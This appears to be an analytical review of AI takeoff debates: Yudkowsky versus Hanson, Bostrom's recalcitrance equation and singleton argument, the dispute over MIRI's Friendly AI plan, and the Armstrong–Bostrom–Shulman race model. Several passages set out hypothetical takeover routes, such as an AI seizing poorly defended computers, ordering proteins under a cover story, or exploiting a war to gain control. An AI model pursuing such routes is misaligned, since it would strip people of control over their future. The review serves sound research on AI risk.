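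Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of how a process can cross from stalling to exploding was the nuclear reactor, which he explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Adding uranium raises *k* because a neutron then has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes.

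In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought the first such pile to a *k* of 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold. It rose this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. Without those late neutrons, at the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown as much in 1.4 seconds. Fermi knew this in advance because he understood uranium. Someone who only piled up bricks and watched the dials could have unexpectedly set off a dangerous reaction.

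Yudkowsky said he did not intend this comparison as an argument by analogy, and it can't be one, because nobody knows *k* for an AI. But it explains why he gave little weight to the fact that no intelligence explosion had happened yet.

### Spare hardware and unshared insights

An AI might also cross the threshold by getting more computers. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it already had in mind would take fifty years. He then imagined it taking over poorly defended machines across the internet, or renting others. He suggested that ten thousand times as much computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold, cutting the fifty years to five, which is still too slow to count as a fast takeoff. But each later improvement would also run on the additional hardware, and so might lead to further improvements sooner.

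Computers were also much faster than neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. A processor in 2008 could run two billion steps per second. Yudkowsky suspected that nobody yet knew how to use this speed for thinking, and that whoever found out would suddenly be able to make thought much faster. He contrasted our ancestors' brains, which grew fivefold over five million years, with an AI that might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

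Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected the biggest jump, the real intelligence explosion, at about the point when an AI became as good at AI theory as its builders. It could then rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as tidy its own code.

Yudkowsky also had to explain why a competitor could not do the same a week later. Part of his answer was that the early gains would be hard to pass on. People cannot install a better memory algorithm in their heads, and AIs with different designs could not easily exchange parts. An AI that had seized the internet's spare computers might also defend them against the next AI.

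Secrecy was another reason to expect one project to leap ahead. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had been willing to share his invention with other scientists. Yudkowsky thought that competitors share most readily when they have similar values and expect gradual rewards. Projects that disagree about what an AI should do, and that see being first as finding the Holy Grail, have much less reason to publish. This seems right about motives, but a project can keep its secret only if nobody leaves for a rival and nobody else has the same idea independently.

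Yudkowsky thought his analysis allowed for several courses of development. In the one he feared most, programmers with little real understanding build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very clever human, works out how intelligence works, and then surpasses everyone. He thought it less likely that researchers would smoothly raise an AI to average human ability while it contributed little to its own design and already used huge amounts of hardware. The large language models of the 2020s have so far looked more like this second course.

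He also described how a Friendly AI might take off. Its builders would understand intelligence well enough to make only changes that they could prove safe, or at least not catastrophic. They would work faster because of this insight, though having to be precise would slow them down. The AI might also have to wait while somebody verified its goals, as in the controlled ascent of 2001, so part of the safety delay would come during takeoff.

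### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson opened the debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, use the better tools to make still better ones, and keep the main results to itself. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

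Tools do improve other tools, and sometimes several improve together very quickly. But Hanson observed that these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of brains or industry. He would also distrust a company that talked about its return on investment, because people who believed they were about to take over the world would probably talk about something else.

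Hanson thought that Engelbart had come closest to trying the plan. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood what computers could do earlier than almost anybody, and he had years to exploit his lead. But his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

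Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A team that keeps its work to itself gives up most of that help.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the process that made them, since a better mouse left its user's brain unchanged. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build on their successes more readily than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky's distinction is real and probably explains part of Engelbart's failure, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about small insights. An AI that could rewrite its own code might still need thousands of these insights, and would have to find them all itself if it worked alone.

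In 2010 Hanson made the point again with a parody about cities. One analysis valued the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organised themselves there, but nobody understands very well how the city works. In the parody, some brilliant people discover a deep theory of cities, build a far better one, and use the profits to design an unbeatable war machine. Hanson said nobody worries about this because a good city depends on getting lots of details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

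Yudkowsky's best evidence that a few changes might matter enormously was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but only humans build cities. General intelligence, he suggested, might become far more powerful once the last necessary part is in place. He called this only a light suggestion, because five million years of separate evolution left room for many changes.

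Hanson gave a different explanation in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. In his reading of the research, a human without culture is not much cleverer than a chimpanzee. Our ancestors pulled ahead because modest improvements in watching, copying and communicating let them accumulate discoveries. This partly supports both men. Small changes did carry one species past a threshold and far ahead of all the others, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the gains built up across a population whose members learned from one another rather than in a single brain.

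### What happened to earlier leaders

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the second best. The gap tends to grow if resources are unequal, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if there are many competitors, or if they buy from each other or can copy each other's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

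The gap between leaders and followers has been large in some past transitions and small in others. The form of life from which we descend seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between early and late adopters. Hanson attributed this mainly to leaks, because people could see what their neighbours were doing and copy it. Information had come to leak more easily over time, which he thought boded well for the next transition.

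Yudkowsky distrusted this use of history. He argued that a pattern need not continue once its causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, and Yudkowsky said he would be indignant if engineers who thought a million times faster did not speed it up. Hanson answered that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Even so, Hanson put the chance that the old pattern of growth would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half, so his confidence that no single AI would suddenly take over must have rested on more than the trend.

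Much of the disagreement was about how much AI projects would share. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be describing many AIs, each expert in a few fields, that trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy. He thought this could not happen because even a narrow human ability depends on many specialised parts of the brain working together, so a program with real common sense in one field would already need most of what makes a mind general. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on common standards. Builders who adopt the standards can use one another's work, he argued, and those who don't tend to fall behind.

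Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. General-purpose systems became far more important than a market in specialist minds, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But several companies built similar systems using largely shared methods, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Leaks matter more when growth is rapid. If the world economy doubled every month, and two projects grew at that rate but shared nothing, a project with a six-month lead would always have 64 times its rival's resources. In an economy that takes twenty years to double, the same lead would give it only about 2 per cent more. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on leaks, because his own forecast could produce a very unequal world if the leading project kept its discoveries to itself.

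The two men also disagreed about how an intelligent machine would turn its lead into physical power. Hanson doubted that a week-old AI could take over the world with a few proteins ordered by post, and pointed out that building the necessary equipment undetected would be harder if manufacturing remained spread across many places. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of cells that assemble proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories, and that a sufficiently clever AI could invent a cover story for its orders. Hanson was probably right that this would require extraordinary competence. If the AI took months to acquire it, other projects would have those months to respond.

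### What a unit of thought can buy

By 2013, Yudkowsky wanted something better than competing analogies. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he proposed that researchers study the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or a group of AIs, can use its thinking to obtain more or faster hardware or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking that it can use in the same way. The open problem was how much each round would yield. He borrowed the reactor's *k* as a loose label and sketched three possible answers.

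If *k* is well below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". This could happen if every small gain in performance takes a huge increase in effort, so that work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000, reinvestment raises the result only from about 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world, people might build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that they were not worth the money.

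If *k* is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking and the economy grows faster and faster, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above one and an AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an "intelligence explosion", and the first system to achieve this may leave everyone else behind.

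Yudkowsky hoped that researchers could write down different return curves and use the history of evolution, chess programs and computer hardware to rule some of them out, though he did not expect anyone to calculate the answer as Fermi had. This was an advance on the blog debate because each side would have to say what evidence would count against its view. The next section covers Bostrom's simpler equation for the same problem.

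High returns would still not determine who benefits from them. An explosive *k* might apply to one AI or to the world's whole population of AIs, and Yudkowsky's definition allowed for both. A small lump of uranium fizzles because most neutrons escape before they hit anything, while a larger pile would sustain a reaction. Hanson in effect thought that a single project was like the small lump, because most of the ideas needed to improve its AI would come from outside and many of its own ideas would lead to improvements elsewhere.

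### Seizing control and losing control

Towards the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson asked in "Friendly Projects vs. Products" what people who worried about Friendly AI were afraid of. They might fear that a project would win the race and treat the losers badly, or that its product, the AI, would rebel against the people who built it.

Hanson thought the danger from projects was usually moderate and people had ordinary ways of reducing it. He compared these to a move in the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who profit from the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can fight, but can also buy control of the country making the threat. Rival AI projects could likewise buy shares in each other, merge, or agree to exchange information. Leaks and common standards would further reduce the inequality between projects, even if nobody intended this. The main obstacle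 would be distrust, which also hinders many other kinds of human cooperation.

Hanson was also fairly relaxed about products, because builders have strong reasons not to create something that turns on them. But he noted that the owners of a successful AI would keep much of the benefit, while an extremely destructive one would mostly harm outsiders, so a project might accept more risk than was good for the world. He allowed that this could justify wider regulation. Otherwise, he expected disasters to come mainly from builders overestimating their control over their machine.

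Yudkowsky said that products were his main concern. Hanson then added a note locating the problem in "the tails of the distribution of bias among project leaders", meaning the few leaders who were much too confident. If every leader agreed that the danger was very serious, he thought, they would take nearly the right precautions by isolating their AIs, testing the AIs' values, and slowing development enough to keep track of what was happening.

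This is a useful way to describe the fear of a reckless rival, because the world can be in danger even if the average project is sensible. If each leader independently has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerously overconfident, ten projects have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such leader. Hanson granted that designing a safe AI and advertising the design might persuade such leaders. But he suggested that it might work better to build institutions that produce a believable consensus about the risk, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

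The weakest part of his account is the assumption that leaders who understood the danger would slow down. A leader can judge the risk correctly and still hurry, for fear that a less careful rival will finish first. Cross-ownership would help, since a company that owns a large share of its rival loses less by coming second and can delay longer for safety. But dividing the profits fairly doesn't make the AI safe, and cross-ownership wouldn't help the shareholders if the winning AI killed everyone.

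### The plan to build a Friendly AI first

For many years, Yudkowsky's answer to reckless builders was to build AI before they did, and he usually spoke of his institute, or something equivalent, creating the first Friendly AI. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) restated Fox and Sotala's objection, that the less constrained team would probably win, as a contest between Dr. Good, who spends years on testing, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight". The hope was that the fight would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good.

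This hope depends on secrecy. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he completes his safety work, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the machine. Hanson saw leaks as a protection because they stop one project from taking over the world. But leaks also take away the lead that a careful project needs in order to delay for safety. Openness therefore makes people safer only if they have more to fear from a single ruler than from a careless builder.

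Other critics doubted that a small team was the right group to solve the problem. *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that if a few people could make AI safe over several decades, a large part of the AI community could probably do it in a fraction of the time. This larger effort would become more likely as powerful AI came visibly closer, leaving a small early team with much less to do unless AI arrived too suddenly for anyone else to react. A fast takeoff was therefore important to the plan both because it would allow one team to protect everybody and because it would make the work hard to postpone.

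A small team would also have to know when it had succeeded. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, another LessWrong post from 2013, argued that a Friendly AI seemed to need complete and correct answers to many different philosophical problems, and that philosophy's poor record gave little reason to expect one group to find them all.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had been arguing against the plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) claimed that people could have seen it was a bad plan even without knowing how hard the technical problem would be. Dai argued that the team was relying on its own new and controversial theory of ethics, and that the plan would have put enormous power in the hands of a few people. Most of the world would not have trusted them with that power, and going ahead anyway would have broken widely held moral rules. Dai also blamed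 the plan for inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race, and for drawing attention away from calls for a pause.

Dai's most interesting objection is that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every safety problem before launch. Some problems are "illegible", meaning roughly that people find them hard to notice or explain. A cautious team would therefore refuse to switch the AI on, and its work would have been pointless. Switching it on anyway would be reckless. Because nobody can tell when the safety work is finished, the delay has no natural end, and no realistic lead is long enough to cover it.

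Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described his reply as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He thought Dai had confused building a Friendly AI with telling people about the dangers of AI. The publicity might have encouraged competitors, but he doubted anybody founded DeepMind out of fear that MIRI would finish first. DeepMind took a very different technical approach, and its founders probably did not expect MIRI to build anything powerful.

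Byrnes accepted most of the other complaints but thought they applied to whoever built such an AI. A large international project would also miss hidden problems, place a few people close to immense power, and have to rely on doubtful philosophy. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. He had understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse.

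That defence depends on the alternatives. Dai proposed delaying AI while increasing the number of exceptionally intelligent people who could work on safety, for instance through embryo selection. Byrnes answered that existing geniuses had probably done more to bring dangerous AI closer than to make it safe, so having more of them might just speed everything up. He has a point, but Dai had also proposed a delay, and a long enough delay would help people of ordinary intelligence too. The dispute depends on whether the world can hold back every careless builder for decades. Byrnes thought it could gain some time but would eventually fail.

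Participants even disagreed about the history. One who had spent many hours with MIRI's researchers over a decade remembered their main plan as making technical progress, building a wider field and improving the judgment of the people who would make the important decisions. Another recalled MIRI deliberately switching in about 2016 from designing an AI that would take charge of the future to designing a limited one that would stabilise the world while people worked on the full problem. MIRI's aims were probably more mixed than Dai's summary suggests, though Dai's critics came to accept there had been a serious strategic debate.

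### When safety work becomes worth doing

In the 2019 interview, Hanson told AI Impacts that Yudkowsky's argument for early safety work was perfectly plausible if one accepted the scenario behind it. If AI arrives all at once, in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, people have to act beforehand. Since they can't tell when it will arrive, they have to start now.

He thought everything depended on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Suppose AI is on average two centuries away. If it will appear in one leap that is equally likely in any year, there is a half-per-cent chance of it next year and about a 5 per cent chance within a decade, which is enough to justify preparing immediately. If it will come through thousands of small steps, it might take 10 per cent more or less than two centuries, so it will almost certainly not arrive in the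 next decade.

Hanson expected the small steps. He cited locomotives, whose speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly, and academic citations, of which a few famous papers receive only a modest share. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human Go players, looked to him like a lump, but not an unusual one by the standards of the previous seventy years.

If Hanson was right, most safety work should wait until there are concrete systems to work on. Engineers can make cars safer by studying crashes, since each crash is small and there are many of them. They can also check a nuclear plant for failures that have never happened, but only with a detailed design. Hanson compared early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He still wanted some people to think about the problem, if only to notice when it was time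 for more work, and suggested that a hundred might be enough. He worried that a much larger group of enthusiasts would raise false alarms for decades and that nobody would listen when the danger was real.

This advice relied on Hanson's belief that human-level AI was at least a century away, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that the estimate now looks much too long. His argument about small steps doesn't depend on that estimate. Progress can be both smooth and rapid, in which case builders would still see faults in weaker systems before they built the strongest ones, but would have only a few years to learn from them. Hanson said the time to build up a field is when the years it needs roughly match the years remaining.

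Hanson also said he would change his mind if a system's architecture, or overall design, turned out to matter much more than he thought. As a former AI researcher, he had noticed that people credited architecture for a good system when the hard work of getting the details right seemed to matter more. A better architecture that improved performance by 10 per cent would be useful but wouldn't put anyone far ahead, while one that improved it a hundredfold could suddenly make the first team to find it a hundred times better than everyone else. He suggested that researchers could measure the effect of architecture by building systems with different architectures and varying the effort put into each.

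## Bostrom's account of takeoff and the first race model, 2013–2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put in order the main claims of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which a newcomer would have had trouble finding. One chapter is about how quickly an AI could improve, and the next is about whether the leading project could then take control of the world. A year earlier, Bostrom had co-written a mathematical model of a race between AI projects, used to calculate how much safety each project would give up to win.

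In the book, takeoff begins when an AI matches an ordinary adult with a developed country's information sources and technology. It ends at "strong superintelligence", an ability vastly greater than all humanity's combined. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how much time they leave people to react. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, so people could do little except carry out plans they had already made. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, which is long enough to use existing institutions but too short to build new ones. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so governments would have time to negotiate treaties and replace their early plans with better ones. A three-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms, although many later writers would call it slow.

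Bostrom admitted that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the change to farming took longer still. Even so, he thought a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom based this on a simple equation for the rate at which a system's intelligence, *I*, increases:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

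*O* is optimization power, the skilled design effort going into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. An AI improves quickly if a lot of good work goes into it, if it is easy to improve, or both. Bostrom called the equation qualitative, since there is no agreed unit for any of the three quantities.

Recalcitrance can change as work progresses. In a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them. Bostrom thought most ways of raising intelligence without machines had high recalcitrance. For example, people put enormous effort into making organisations work better, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. He suspected an AI near human level could be much easier to improve.

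One reason was that a single missing insight might hold a project back for years. Once somebody found it, the AI could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. An AI might also contain a general reasoning system that kept improving but was still worse than its specialised programs. Outsiders would see a great deal of progress, but only after the general system overtook the specialised ones.

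Bostrom also expected two kinds of unused resources. The first was content, and he imagined an AI that understood text only as well as a ten-year-old but read fast enough to master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The second was spare hardware, which Yudkowsky had also pointed to. The owners of an AI that ran on a personal computer could give it thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars. Bostrom noted that neither resource would help much if the AI had already used it on the way to human level. This is roughly what happened with large language models, which were trained on much of the internet, using very expensive computer clusters, while they were still well below human level at most kinds of work.

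His argument about optimization power does not depend on unused resources. He split the effort going into an AI into three parts:

*O* = *O*(system) + *O*(project) + *O*(world)

At first, nearly all the effort to improve the AI comes from the project's staff and from outside research that the project can use. This effort probably grows once the AI looks promising, because investors and researchers want to join in. Later the AI may contribute more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, any gain in the AI's ability also increases the effort that goes into improving it. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially.

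He worked through a more dramatic case. Suppose that a constant outside effort, *c*, doubles an AI's ability every 18 months. Constant effort produces this kind of growth only if the AI becomes easier to improve as it gets better, so that *R* = 1/*I* and d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, and from then on the equation is

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

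The next doubling takes about 7.5 months instead of 18, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Shortly before 18 months, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom pointed out that a real system would run into physical limits before then.

By his own definitions this is a moderate takeoff, since it lasts a year and a half even when counted from the crossover. He thought doubling times could be as short as seconds if the improvements were purely in software, but the equation cannot show whether they would be. The result also depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If *R* instead rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and the AI improves at a constant rate, even though it is doing all the work of improving itself. The equation clearly states the disagreement about diminishing returns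 but doesn't settle it, and Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level and that a slow takeoff was still possible.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a mostly admiring review of the book, Brundage (2015) collected objections to both terms of the fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that recalcitrance might rise steeply because many problems grow exponentially harder. He thought humans might face the same difficulty, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on the book, questioned the effect of effort because she had found surprisingly little evidence that technologies with more funding improve much faster. Funding is a crude measure of effort, though, and no funder has ever paid for the kind of increase Bostrom had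 in mind, in which the number and speed of researchers both grow with each success.

Grace also asked the group why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money, which likewise produces more of itself, grows at a steady rate. One participant answered that redesigning one's own mind is an entirely new kind of investment, and that today's steady economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This is a good reason to expect faster growth after the crossover, but it is equally compatible with Hanson's forecast, in which the whole economy speeds up together.

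### From a lead to a singleton

In Bostrom's account, whether one project ends up in charge depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. In past contests over strategic technologies, that gap had typically been a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

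He then explained how a project could win even if its rival had already begun its own takeoff. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its rival, so it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling its competitors. He compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and speeds down the other side.

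His own equation shows how much the leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is only about 26 per cent more capable at the crossover. Seventeen months later, it is nearly eight times as capable. By the time the leader's ability has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as its rival.

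When growth comes mostly at the end, the total length of takeoff is a poor guide to how long a project can delay or how much time a late starter has to catch up. In Bostrom's one-year example, if the leader spends five months of its six-month lead on safety, it still finishes first, but only by a month, and by then its rival is two months past the crossover. Whether a one-month lead is decisive depends on how much of the growth happens in the final weeks. If the leader delayed for seven months, it would finish a month behind, and whether its rival's lead was decisive would depend on the same thing.

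The example also assumes that the lead survives the nine slower months. Grace observed that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from outside the AI, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps followers, but he thought a project that fell too far behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI would also have an advantage over any human organisation because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe, but the project still has to trust its staff until the AI does most of the research itself.

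Bostrom also expected a state that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise any promising project on its territory, and perhaps to steal or destroy foreign ones. But he thought it quite possible that intelligence agencies would fail to notice in time, since AI research needs less visible equipment than many other dangerous technologies.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to choose to use it. The United States might have been able to impose a world order during its atomic monopoly, which lasted until 1949. Some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, argued for launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler alternative, the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted, and neither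 approach led to a singleton.

Bostrom gave several reasons why people hold back in such a position. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. They follow moral rules, and they know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries. Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A war of conquest would also have caused appalling losses. A superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons for restraint. It could want resources without limit, understand the consequences better, act as a single agent, and be so far ahead that it could disarm everybody else with almost no losses.

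This is a strong argument about an AI that acts for itself, but it is weaker if the AI faithfully obeys its owners. The only clear change for the owners is that conquest would be easier. They may still have scruples, and they would certainly still have to worry about one another. Bostrom's argument that a takeoff would lead to a singleton is therefore most convincing if the builders have already lost control of the AI, and in that case it matters least which of them finished first.

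### Christiano's dissent

Paul Christiano doubted in the reading group that AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage without very rapid change. His reason was mostly arithmetic, based on a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A critic thought this was far too demanding, because a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, or could steal wealth instead of producing it.

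Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output, $10 trillion a year out of roughly $80 trillion. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also doubted that theft would help. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment, so a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

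He did describe one way in which a small company could suddenly become powerful. If the world discovered that some neglected resource, such as skill in AI research, was worth more than almost anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. But the change would have to be abrupt and unexpected, since otherwise investors would have bid up the resource's price beforehand. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, and added that clearer communication and better decisions could make it even less likely.

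The best counterexample in the discussion was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Other participants objected that the Spaniards had brought devastating diseases and recruited large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI could recruit allies too, by advising one side in a human war and emerging in charge at the end. The Spanish example shows that a small share of the world's output can sometimes be enough for conquest. But it also fits Christiano's view fairly well, because the Aztecs and Incas had no warning and no experience of such an enemy. If AI develops gradually, governments will have had some of both.

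### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety teams would sacrifice in a race to build the first AI. They assumed that this AI would be extremely powerful, so every team would badly want to finish first, but they did not address how takeoff works.

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

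A team with enmity *e* toward its rivals values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's perfectly safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower could win with a safety of just under *s* − *d*, which is also what winning would be worth to it. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners does not pay as long as

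*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e* if its lead, *d*, is smaller than the enmity, *e*, and complete safety otherwise. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *d*/*e* in the first case and zero in the second. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with *d* as the gap between the top two.

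Take a lead of 0.2:

- If *e* is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent. The follower would have to give up all its precautions to win.
- If *e* is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. The follower could win with a safety of 0.3, but losing is also worth 0.3 to it.
- If *e* is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and there is no disaster. The follower could win with a safety of 0.8, but it gets 0.8 by letting the leader win.

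The teams' abilities are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how much they mind losing to each other. The time a project has for safety therefore depends on its rival's attitude to losing as well as the size of its lead. It can use nearly all of its lead for precautions if the rival would be fairly content to lose, but very little if the rival is desperate.

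The formulas also imply that the leader can be better off losing. Suppose the lead is only 0.1 and *e* is 0.4. The leader's safety is then 0.25, and there is a 75 per cent chance of a disaster. But if the leader could publicly commit itself to complete safety before the follower chose, the follower would win with a safety of just under 0.9, and the chance of a disaster would fall to about 10 per cent. The leader would value this outcome at about 0.54, more than twice the 0.25 it gets by winning.

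The leader can't get there just by being more careful, because in the original race the follower has cut its own safety to 0.15. If the leader slows down alone, the follower wins with an AI that will probably cause a disaster. Both teams have to act together, or one has to make a commitment that the other believes. Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams on better terms could consider agreements of this kind.

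#### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually more dangerous when the teams know more about one another, contrary to what most people would expect. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability decides most races. When *μ* is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions usually wins, and the only stable outcome is for every team to take none.

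With no information, all *n* teams choose the same safety, *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the cut raises its expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if this is 1 or more, every team is completely safe.

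The table gives the chance of a disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is harmful because it lets teams see when cutting corners will work. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and in most of those situations a small cut wouldn't change who wins. A leader that can see its rivals' progress will cut safety to stay ahead of a close one. If it is far ahead, it will take every precaution, but in this model that benefit doesn't make up for the harm.

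Although an unknown lead makes every pause risky, it also makes recklessness a poor bet, because a team may be giving up safety in a race it would have won or lost anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their models' scores on the same tests, so they know far more about how they compare.

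An exception to this result is that when enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for the teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. With two teams and enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private. It is still lowest, at 50 per cent, if no team knows any capability, including its own.

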